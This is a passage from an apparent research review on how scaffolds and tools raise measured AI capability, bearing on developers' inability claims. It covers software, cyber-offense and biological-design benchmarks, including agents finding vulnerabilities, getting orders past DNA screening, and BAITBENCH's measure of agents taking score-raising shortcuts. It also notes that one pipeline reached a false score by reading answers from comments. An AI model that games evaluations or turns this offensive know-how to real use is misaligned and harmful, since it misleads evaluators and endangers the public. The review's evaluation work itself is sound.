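On larger sets of software tasks, the choice of scaffold also usually made little difference to accuracy. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares seven models in three scaffolds, including Claude Code and the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. On the larger of its two task sets, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds running the same model were at most 5 points. Averaged over models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), switching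 among three scaffolds barely affected accuracy on 642 tasks for two of the three models tested. One of them, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another scaffold.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model's success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance because there were so few tasks. But tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and OpenCode used more than 1.1 million.

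A scaffold that uses fewer tokens matters to an inability claim even if it is no more accurate, because it allows more attempts within the same token budget. At similar success rates, one attempt in OpenCode uses as many tokens as about 40 in Goose. If the hypothetical model had an independent 6% chance of success on each attempt at every task, which is the most favourable case for retries, 40 attempts would raise its success rate to 92%. The cost difference may be less than 40-fold, since OpenCode's total includes cached tokens, which providers usually discount.

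Using more tokens does not guarantee a better result either. Vats and Golev cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where one scaffold used 257 million input tokens and scored 52.1%, while another used 4 million and scored 57.8%.

### Comparisons with larger gaps

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects bigger differences from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found that Claude Code gave the same model no advantage, but it used different tasks and a scaffold that suited Opus, whereas the leaderboard's standard scaffold has to serve every model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a gap.

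The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in shared scaffolds, shows larger differences between scaffolds. On 50 tasks that required fixing real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such work, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold. If a developer had set a capability limit of 20% on these tasks and tested GPT-5 only in the generalist scaffold, it would have made an inability claim that any customer with SWE-Agent could have disproved.

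Zhang and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 software tasks. Their minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history. The fullest scaffold checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest raised success by 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and by 13 points for GLM-5.1.

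They calculated that the choice of scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the choice of model. This ratio depends heavily on the design, because they deliberately chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard. The choice of model would have mattered much more if the comparison had included a weak model and a strong one. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are more useful for judging a safety margin. The hypothetical developer's 14-point margin would barely have covered them, even though all three scaffolds in the experiment could already run code.

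### The same score from different tasks

A model can get the same overall score with two different scaffolds but solve different tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They could not tell whether overall scores varied more between models or between scaffolds. But they estimated an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold affected which tasks an agent solved more than the choice of model did.

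For example, Vats and Golev found that OpenHands, their third scaffold, solved 69% of tasks that required writing a program from scratch, while OpenCode solved 38%. OpenCode did better than OpenHands on other tasks, and their overall success rates were equal.

Such differences matter because an attacker can try more than one scaffold. If the hypothetical model solves 6 tasks in 100 in each of four scaffolds, and no task is solved in more than one, someone who uses all four can solve 24. That is above the 20% limit, although the model stays below it in each scaffold alone. Some overlap is likely in practice, but a developer who records only total scores cannot tell how much.

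Hardy and colleagues also examine whether testing more tasks would help. They define a benchmark's reliability for ranking models as

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model, task)/*n* + *V*(model, scaffold)/*m* + *V*(rest)/(*nm*)],

where *n* is the number of tasks and *m* the number of scaffolds. *V*(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V*(model, task) and *V*(model, scaffold) measure how much a model's relative performance depends on the task and the scaffold, and *V*(rest) is the remaining variation. A larger *n* reduces every source of error except *V*(model, scaffold)/*m*, which only more scaffolds can reduce. For one web-browsing benchmark, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

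A developer who has tested many tasks in one scaffold will therefore often learn more from a second scaffold than from further tasks. Hardy and colleagues also found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and a capability limit depends on the score. Their exact figures are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds.

### Why the results differ

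*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes a hypothesis that would reconcile many of these findings. Below a floor, an agent cannot work at all, for example because it has no way to run a command. Just above the floor, a few basic parts, such as a shell and a way to read and write files, raise the success rate steeply. Beyond that is a plateau, where more engineering improves things like convenience and safety but adds little to the success rate.

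METR's comparison fits the pattern that better scaffolds add little once a model has a working loop and tools, which ReAct already provided. For software tasks, the generalist scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard was probably still at a stage where improvements would bring large gains. The hypothetical developer tested its model with little or no scaffolding, so the agent builder's additions are the kind that should help most.

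How much the choice of scaffold matters depends on the model. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name for models small enough to run on a laptop. Wang and Huang tested a model with about 2 billion parameters on 18 multi-step tasks, scoring each from 0 to 1 based on the files the model produced. The model averaged 0.82 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other scaffolds. For larger models, Mingbird's lead over the best alternative was only 0.05 to 0.13.

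In the other scaffolds, the small model usually failed by giving up. It stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird prevents some of this by checking the files before it accepts a task as finished. When Wang and Huang turned off most of these checks, the average on a separate set of tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Telling the model in the prompt to check its work did not close the gap between Mingbird and the others. Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, so Mingbird's lead may be smaller elsewhere. But another small model showed the same pattern, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a separate comparison in which one lightweight model's success rate varied by up to 44 points across six scaffolds.

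A small model's poor score is therefore weak evidence of inability if the scaffold was made for large models. Someone who improves the scaffold need not be an expert, since AI models can write one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, and the best scaffold raised its score from 0.49 to 0.91 on tasks that require reasoning about other people's beliefs. The gains were smaller when the model receiving the scaffold was stronger.

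Extra structure can even make a strong model perform worse. *MAPLE* (2026) adds a memory of rules and past experience to agents that operate mobile phones. The memory helped smaller models, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash saw diminishing returns and sometimes performed worse, probably because fixed rules cut short the exploration these models use to recover from mistakes.

Time limits affect comparisons too. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes. With MiniMax M2.5, OpenCode ran out of time on 10 of the 50 tasks, so a longer limit might have raised OpenCode's score. Most real attackers would not face a 15-minute limit, so a developer who uses one needs a reason to think that longer runs would not succeed.

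Some of the disagreement is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer service tasks by 26.7 points, but the test had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference is four tasks.

Software faults are another cause, and they tend to make agents look less capable than they are. One fault interrupted Starace's runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different version of a program than the grader did, and agents lost 13 trials as a result. METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this fault by reading transcripts of tasks on which one scaffold did much worse than another. A developer who tests only one scaffold can't make that comparison, and could sign an inability claim based partly on a score that a bug had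 lowered.

### Tools against no tools

When an attestation is based on a test without tools, the most relevant comparison is between the model alone and an agent with the tools its builder will supply. METR's and Starace's tests cannot substitute for this comparison, because every scaffold in them already had tools. They become useful once a developer has tested one good agent and wants to know how much a different scaffold might add.

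Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, come closer to what the attestation needs. They compared general-purpose language models answering alone with agents that could also use specialist scientific models. The agents had to choose a specialist model, prepare the data and write the code to run it. For the main experiments, they used three sizes of Qwen3.5 and varied the agents' instructions, time limits and other settings, running each configuration five times.

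| Task | Measure | Model alone | Agent, average of finished runs | Specialist used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate galaxies' redshift from images | *R*² | −2.70 | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| Recognise promoter regions in DNA | Correlation | −0.03 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Predict how RNA folds | *F*₁ | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Answer astronomy questions | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On the DNA and RNA tasks, the models had essentially no ability by themselves, while the agents came close to the specialists' results. Retries alone could not have produced this gain. Many agents ran out of time, but the RNA average is still about 0.39 if every unfinished run counts as zero. A finding that the model alone could not do these two tasks would have been accurate, but badly misleading about the agent.

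The galaxy result is less impressive than it looks. Always guessing the mean would give an *R*² of zero, and the agents scored slightly below that on average, though much better than the model alone. Wiedmann and colleagues also picked tasks for which published specialist models exist, so their results show how much a tool can add when it supplies what a model lacks, rather than how much tools add in general.

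The agents also did better when their instructions named the right specialist and explained how to use it. In the main experiments, this had more effect than the size of the language model, though for Claude Sonnet 5, tested separately, extra time had the largest effect. Writing good documentation for a tool may therefore raise an agent's capability as much as switching to a stronger model. Single runs were unreliable, because in 42% of configurations the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others.

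Tools can also lower scores. On the astronomy questions, the language model was much better than the specialist, but the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and lost 28 points of accuracy. In *AgentHop* (2026), which tests 19 models on questions about networks of scientific papers, models that were weaker without tools tended to gain more from them, but three models did worse with tools than without. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions correctly without tools. When they had a related tool they did not need, the share they answered fell to 63.5%.

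A developer therefore can't assume that the configuration with the most tools will score highest. To support an inability claim, it should test the model with and without tools and use the higher result for each dangerous task.

### Whether safety behaviour changes too

Scaffolds had less effect on average in one large test of safety behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 60,112 scored answers, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

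The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the replies. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. This process often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, without splitting the question. Part of the map-reduce effect may therefore come from a change in what the benchmark measured.

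The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately, even though the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the overall variation in results.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a smaller test of agents, also found no clear effect from changing scaffolds. It measures how often agents take shortcuts that raise their score on a machine learning task without solving it. GPT-5.4 took shortcuts somewhat more often on a shared scaffold than on its usual one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat less often, but neither change was statistically significant.

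These results are about what models tend to do, which can stay the same while a new tool changes what they can do. They are also incomplete evidence about behaviour, because Gringras tested answers to questions, whereas *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent receives much longer and more complex inputs and also acts on its surroundings. A developer could cite *Safety Under Scaffolding* to argue that a simple loop will probably not make a model much more biased or sycophantic on average, but the paper gives no evidence that the resulting agent stays below a limit on hacking ability.

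## Experiments on cyber capability

Most of the evidence so far comes from harmless tasks, but several research teams have measured the same effect on hacking itself, either on practice systems or with the software's maker informed. The gains range from modest improvements to a rise from no successes to more than half.

### Eight GPU-hours of self-improvement

It is usually clear whether an attack worked, so an agent can use its own successes and failures to improve. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone with a small computing budget could improve an agent this way without outside help. They put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, into an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. The main test was 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a contest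 for high-school students.

The agent solved 58% of the challenges in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, each consisting of one model response and the result of its tool calls. With 8 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, at a total cost of less than $36, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline, or at least 23 percentage points. This is well over the hypothetical developer's 14-point safety margin.

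Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of change, and only one of them altered the model's weights.

| Change | Part altered | Unsolved challenges out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Scaffold | 15.1 after one attempt, 7.0 after ten |
| Have the model rewrite the prompt after each failure | Scaffold | 16.2 after one attempt, 6.7 after ten |
| Allow more rounds per attempt | Scaffold | 18.7 with 10 rounds, 15.1 with 30 |
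| Have the model redesign the agent's workflow | Scaffold | 16.2 before, 13.2 after two revisions |
| Fine-tune the model on its own successful runs | Model | 16.2 before, 16.8 after five passes through the data |

The gain of more than 40% is for many attempts compared with one. Wei and colleagues consider rewriting the prompt the riskiest of the five changes. It did best, but its lead over plain retries after ten attempts was no more than a third of a challenge. The model's advice to itself mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

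Training the agent on 33 successful runs from a separate set of challenges helped surprisingly little. Wei and colleagues report that five passes through this data improved its results on the test challenges, but their count of failures is slightly higher after training than before. Ten passes also made the model's attempts less varied, so it gained less from retries. A developer who fine-tuned this model on so little data and then gave it one attempt per challenge would have missed most of the improvement a simple loop could add.

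The redesigned workflow helped by eliminating formatting errors. In the original scaffold, the agent failed an average of 2.9 challenges because its output broke the required format. After two revisions, it failed none for that reason. Because of these errors, the original test could not show whether the model was able to solve those challenges.

Extra rounds helped on the InterCode challenges, which were fairly easy for the model, but hardly at all on harder ones. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 let the model solve 3.6 more of the 36 InterCode challenges, but only 0.5 more of the 40 in Cybench and 1.7 more of the 200 in NYU CTF, two harder benchmarks. Where failed attempts lock accounts or raise alarms, an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand instead of relying on retries or prompt rewriting.

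### A small model in a hand-built pipeline

Qwen could solve most of the InterCode challenges before anyone changed its scaffold. By contrast, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with almost no hacking ability of its own, which has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine weaknesses in it, each of a different type. They also included harmless code that looks suspicious, to mislead simple keyword searches. Their pipeline examined the program in two stages. In the first, several copies of the model with different roles read the source code, and conventional software searched it for known patterns. In the second, the pipeline ran the program on many malformed inputs (fuzzing) while a standard error detector checked for memory faults. The researchers had written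 the starting inputs by hand, and the model produced variations.

The full pipeline found all nine planted weaknesses in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the hand-written inputs, the pattern search and a step that translated findings into standard categories. The model had to write its own inputs, and none triggered a planted weakness, so it scored 0 out of 9 when measured by crashes. It also flagged six lines of source code as suspicious. Two of them contained planted weaknesses, and the model named the right type for one of those two.

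Conventional analysis tools had produced nearly all the findings. Pattern searches and the hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine weaknesses, and purpose-built searches found the other two. The model received credit for one finding, but a search had already made it without the model.

The researchers had also tuned the pipeline on these nine weaknesses through five versions. The pipeline found six with three copies of the model, eight with five copies and nine with seven. To find the last one, they had to add a search designed for that kind of error. An earlier version scored a false 100% because it read the answers from comments in the source code.

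Riegler and colleagues therefore do not claim that 9 out of 9 would hold for other software. They rely on the gap between the two configurations' scores, and argue that tuning did not create it because no amount of tuning would help the model on its own. That is a good defence of the low score, but tuning did raise the high one. On an unfamiliar program, the same pipeline might find far fewer weaknesses, which would shrink the gap. The low score is also imprecise, since the number of planted weaknesses that the model cited correctly varied from none to four between runs of the same configuration.

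### Specialised tools for closed-source software

A stronger model can make much better use of tools. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, studied programs that ship only as machine code, whereas most security tests of AI agents provide source code. They chose 20 Windows components containing 64 functions known to be vulnerable. In one test, agents had to find the vulnerable functions. In another, with 40 cases, they had to validate a reported vulnerability by writing a program that crashed the component under a debugger.

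The researchers tested two commercial agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. By default, each had only basic tools for converting machine code into a readable form. The researchers then connected three specialised tool servers, which let the agents trace connections through the code, look up how to communicate with each component, and compile, run and debug test programs.

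| Tools available | Found by Codex, out of 64 | Found by Claude Code, out of 64 | Validated by Codex, out of 40 | Validated by Claude Code, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | 61 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic tools and a way to run test programs | Not tested | Not tested | 13 | 13 |
| All the tool servers | 64 | 62 | 22 | 26 |

The zero scores are a clear case of a restriction that looks like inability. The agents could not compile or run their test programs, so they never learned what was wrong with them. When given a way to run them, each agent succeeded 13 times, which was at least half of its eventual gain. A developer who tested validation with the basic tools would have recorded 0% for models that reached 55% and 65% with better ones.

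*SWE-Test* (2026) also found that feedback helps, though the effect was smaller. In this benchmark, an agent must find an input that makes a program take a particular path. Feedback raised the share of cases in which agents reached the right function from 62.6% to 75.2%, and the share of near misses they turned into successes from 30.8% to 48.4%.

Lee, Kim and Zhang also built their own scaffold, Slyp. With the same models and all the tool servers, it validated 23 and 27 cases, one more than each commercial agent. This fits the plateau in the general tests. The choice of model still made a large difference. With every tool available, Slyp validated 67.5% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.5% with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

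The validation results are stronger evidence than the discovery results. For discovery, the researchers took the best of three runs on each component. Their list of vulnerable functions also came largely from candidates the three agents found, so it could omit functions all three missed.

### Missing information

Sometimes an agent has adequate tools but does not know where to use them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold on simulated attacks. One set of tasks involved 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the other, the agent already had access to one machine in a simulated company network and had to spread to others. The eight networks contained 156 internal machines.

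GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, succeeding on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, these rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The web hints named the vulnerable pages and, at the most detailed level, the type of vulnerability on each. Some of the failures without hints therefore occurred because the model didn't find the right place to look. If a scanner or another agent can supply that information, the score without hints understates what an attacker could achieve. If the capability limit were 20%, the hints would move the web result from below the limit to above it.

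The number of attempts matters in such simulations too. Riegler and colleagues cite AISI tests in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. A tester who ran either model only once would probably have seen it fail.

### Scaffolds that software designs

Riegler and colleagues needed months of work and considerable expertise to build their pipeline. Automated search makes it harder for a developer to argue on that basis that few attackers could do the same.

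*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that designs scaffolds for teams of agents. It represents a scaffold as a graph that specifies each agent's role, prompt and tools, and how the agents communicate. When a trial fails, AgentFlow uses signals from the target program to identify which part of the scaffold caused the failure, then rewrites that part.

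AgentFlow reached 84.3% on TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6. Riegler and colleagues report that publicly ranked scaffolds running the same model range from roughly 20% to 80% on this benchmark. Its 89 tasks cover general command-line work rather than hacking, so the range is only indirect evidence about cyber capability. Much of the range also seems to reflect the difference between poor and competent scaffolds. The ten best scores in Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a copy of the leaderboard, span a narrower range, from 65.6% to 84.3%, but this spread of almost 19 points is still wider than the hypothetical developer's margin.

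In its other test, AgentFlow used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to find ten real, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Google Chrome browser. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The search ran for a week on 192 graphics processors and used about 32,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4,000 times the compute budget in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The test does not show how many of these vulnerabilities the same model would have found in an ordinary scaffold with the same computing power.

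*Reinforcement Building* (2026) provides that kind of comparison for defensive work. It describes an optimiser that uses records of an agent's runs to build it a better scaffold. On SEC-bench, a benchmark of software security tasks, the original scaffold scored 4.0% and the new ones scored 20.2%, even when the optimiser had no access to the fixes for the vulnerabilities it trained on. The starting score is close to the hypothetical developer's 6%, and a gain of 16.2 points would have used up that developer's whole margin.

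Some of the additions worked only in combination. For example, one instruction required the agent to confirm its fix with a checking tool before finishing. This instruction helped only if the agent could also view and edit the source code reliably. Testing the additions one at a time could therefore miss their combined effect.

### Model alone, tools alone, both and neither

These experiments differ in how much of the result came from the model. Separating the model's contribution from that of the tools, including the scaffold, requires four scores on the same tasks, with the same scoring method and budget: the model alone (*M*), the tools alone (*T*), both together (*B*) and neither (*N*).

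The tools add *B* − *M* to what the model can do, and the model adds *B* − *T* to what the tools can do. The interaction between them is

*I* = *B* − *M* − *T* + *N*.

*I* is positive when the model and tools together achieve more than expected from their separate contributions, and negative when they partly duplicate each other's work.

None of the experiments measured all four scores directly, but their results can fill much of the table. The Windows figures are for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

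| Test | Neither (*N*) | Model alone (*M*) | Tools alone (*T*) | Both (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses, out of 9 | Not run | 0 by crashes, 2 by cited lines | Not run, probably close to 9 | 9 |
| Vulnerable Windows functions found, out of 64 | 0 | 49, with basic tools | At most 35, with a conventional analyser | 62 |
| Windows vulnerabilities validated, out of 40 | 0 | 0, with basic tools | 0 | 26 |

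The zeros for "neither", and for the tools alone in the last row, follow from the design, since nothing could have submitted an answer. The conventional analyser stands in for the tool servers, which cannot search for vulnerabilities by themselves. The analyser also raised more than 200 false alarms at its best setting, while Claude Code with all the tools raised 4.

For the planted weaknesses, *B* − *T* is probably close to zero, so the pipeline would have done about as well without the model. In the validation test, all 26 successes needed both the model and the tools, so *I* is 26. Removing either part leaves no successes, so we can't calculate what share of them belongs to the model. In the discovery test, *I* is −22 because the model and the conventional analyser can each find many of the same functions. Adding their separate scores would count those functions twice.

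Running the scoring program with no model and no analysis tools can expose a faulty test. If Riegler and colleagues had done this, they might have noticed sooner that their program was reading the answers from comments.

The score evaluators most often lack is for the tools alone. It is harder to measure when the tools need an operator to decide what to do with them. For an inability claim, the natural operator is a person with the skills of the attacker in the scenario, such as the low-skilled attacker in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. A much weaker model can serve as a rough substitute. In Slyp, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated 5 of the 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 validated 27, so most of the successes required more than a minimally capable operator.

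### When a model has acquired a capability

It is best to say that a model "acquired" a capability when training has changed its weights, because the model then keeps the ability wherever it is used. People often use the word more broadly, including when an agent built on a model passes a test that the model had failed. Of the changes that Wei and colleagues tried, only fine-tuning changed the weights, and it had little effect.

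In other cases the model could already do the work, and the scaffold stopped it from making avoidable mistakes. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studied scaffolds that improved themselves on software repair tasks in eight programming languages. It counts a failure as recoverable if the agent would plausibly have succeeded by acting differently at a step it could already perform, and if a rule set in advance could have made it do so. Among the failures that its detectors could classify, none of the recovered repairs was beyond what the original model could express. The paper calls the gain "compensation rather than capability extension". The formatting errors in the experiment by Wei and colleagues are similar. In these cases the original test understated what the model could already do.

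In the Windows validation, Opus 4.6 evidently knew a good deal about how to demonstrate a vulnerability, but it could not do so without feedback from a running program. The most accurate description is that the agent acquired the capability when the researchers connected the tools, and that the model supplied a necessary part of it. With the planted weaknesses, by contrast, the pipeline had the capability, and would probably have had nearly all of it without the model.

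Whether an attacker could plausibly obtain the tools and scaffold, and whether the model adds much to what the attacker could do with those tools anyway, matter more to an inability claim than what is said to have "acquired" the capability. If the answer to both questions is yes and the combined agent is dangerous, the claim about the model is false under the definition that Clymer and colleagues use. If the tools would do the same damage without the model, the claim can still be true, although the finished product may be dangerous and need its own assessment.

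Anthropic has proposed a similar comparison for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak zero if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can build any scaffold for it, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if a scaffold proves dangerous. Measurements of such a model's capabilities depend heavily on how well the testers' scaffold suits the model.

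In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured this on a real program that developers use to route requests to language models. Its vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not have remembered published reports about them. An open-source scanner selected suspicious files for an agent to investigate. The researchers tested the agent with a minimal prompt, with a carefully engineered one, and with the engineered prompt plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

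| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

With the minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5. With the engineered prompt, it found 83% as many. Someone who tested only with the minimal prompt would greatly overestimate how far behind the open-weight model is.

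Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise a different comparison, between the minimal prompt and the engineered prompt with the map. After weighting flaws by severity, they report gains of 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5, and conclude that weaker models benefit most. But this comparison changes both the prompt and the map. Adding the map to the engineered prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM did far worse with it.

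With the engineered prompt, each GLM run cost about $71 instead of $13, which suggests that the prompt improved GLM's results partly by making the agent investigate for longer. The share of its reports that reviewers could not confirm also rose, from 13% to 28%. All these figures are approximate, because there were only two runs of each configuration and counts can shift by a third between runs.

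*SWE-Test* recommends keeping the scaffold fixed when ranking models, because the choice of scaffold can materially change the pass rate. That is sensible for a ranking, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how the model performs with its best plausible scaffold, and a scaffold that suits GPT-5.5 may not be the best for GLM.

In a larger comparison of 24 combinations of model and scaffold, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that GLM-5.3, a later model from the same developer as GLM-5.1, confirmed more security flaws than any other. It averaged 121 per run, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna with 105.5 and Claude Opus 5 with 76.5. These models ran in different scaffolds, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would make the most dangerous attacker.

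The models also found different flaws. The 24 combinations together found 265. GLM-5.3 found 160 of these in its two runs, and 38 were found by only one model. An attacker can run several downloaded models on the same target, so testing each model separately would underestimate what that attacker could find.

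## Tests of agents that use biological design tools

Many tests of dangerous biological capability consist of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures how well a model troubleshoots difficult laboratory problems compared with experts. When models could only answer questions, a low score was reasonable evidence that a model would be of little help to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about an agent that can run scientific software, because the software may calculate answers that the model could not give alone. A high score can also overstate what an agent can do, since a model may be able to describe what a program does and still fail to run it.

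### What the software adds

Biological design tools are programs that help scientists predict or change how biological molecules behave. Many are AI models trained on molecular sequences, structures and measurements instead of general text. Some predict a protein's shape, some estimate the effect of changing the protein, and others propose new proteins. Without these tools, a language model has to rely on what it learned in training.

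Biological design tools are hard to use because users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its input, write scripts, interpret technical output and combine several tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. An agent can do some of this work for a user who lacks the skill, using the tools for predictions that the model can't make itself. The Forum warns that testing the model or the tool alone may not reveal what they can do together, and recommends testing the combination.

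Knowing about a tool and operating it are different skills. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on both. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. When agents had to operate two of the tools, most did not succeed every time, and many failures came from mishandled data or other mistakes in working unaided. Adding biological detail to the prompt did not reliably help, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with more of it, so they were probably not held back by a lack of biological knowledge.

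### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks score agents on longer design tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave agents mostly general software. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, gave them specialised biological tools.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Tools | Same model without tools? | Human comparison |
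|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench (June) | 8 | Code, command line, web search, robot simulator | No | 9 to 13 experts per task |
| ABLE (September) | 15, of which 7 refused everything | Web search, a biology code library, a protein-design model | No | 11 experts on 3 of the 9 tasks |
| DRYLAB-Bench (October) | 15 | Six tools that look up or predict properties of proteins | Yes, but with fewer chances to revise | None |

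Only DRYLAB-Bench can show how much tools change a model's score. The other two, like the RAND tests, show what agents can do with tools, but their models might have scored nearly as well without some of the tools.

### Agents against experts

ABC-Bench has three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Agents design DNA fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, try to get an order past suppliers' screening for dangerous sequences, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times. They also recruited biologists who could program and gave them up to five hours per task.

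| Task | Experts, average | Models, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Get past order screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Program a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The averages leave out refusals. On the screening task, three models refused every time and a fourth refused 90% of the time, so the range covers only the other four.

The gap between models and experts is probably smaller than the table suggests. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, but the test required the experts to write code, and some lost marks for coding errors. Liu and colleagues also think that feedback between tasks would have raised the experts' scores. However, the experts worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which contained more hints.

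ABLE covers a protein-design project with a dual-use aim. It has one planning task and eight execution tasks, and at each step the agent receives any correct answers it needs from earlier steps. On the planning task, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.88, well above the experts' average of 0.55. The experts and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 0.86 at running the protein-design model, but Claude Sonnet 4 was better at choosing among finished designs, averaging 0.90 to the experts' 0.70.

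Experience with the tools seemed to matter for people too. The seven experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94 at running the design model, while the four without that experience averaged 0.72. All eleven had relevant scientific training, so a written biology test might not have predicted this difference. But the difference could be due to chance, since one group had only four people.

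Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every execution task. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the eight tasks. Gemini always succeeded at four of them, so the calculation is

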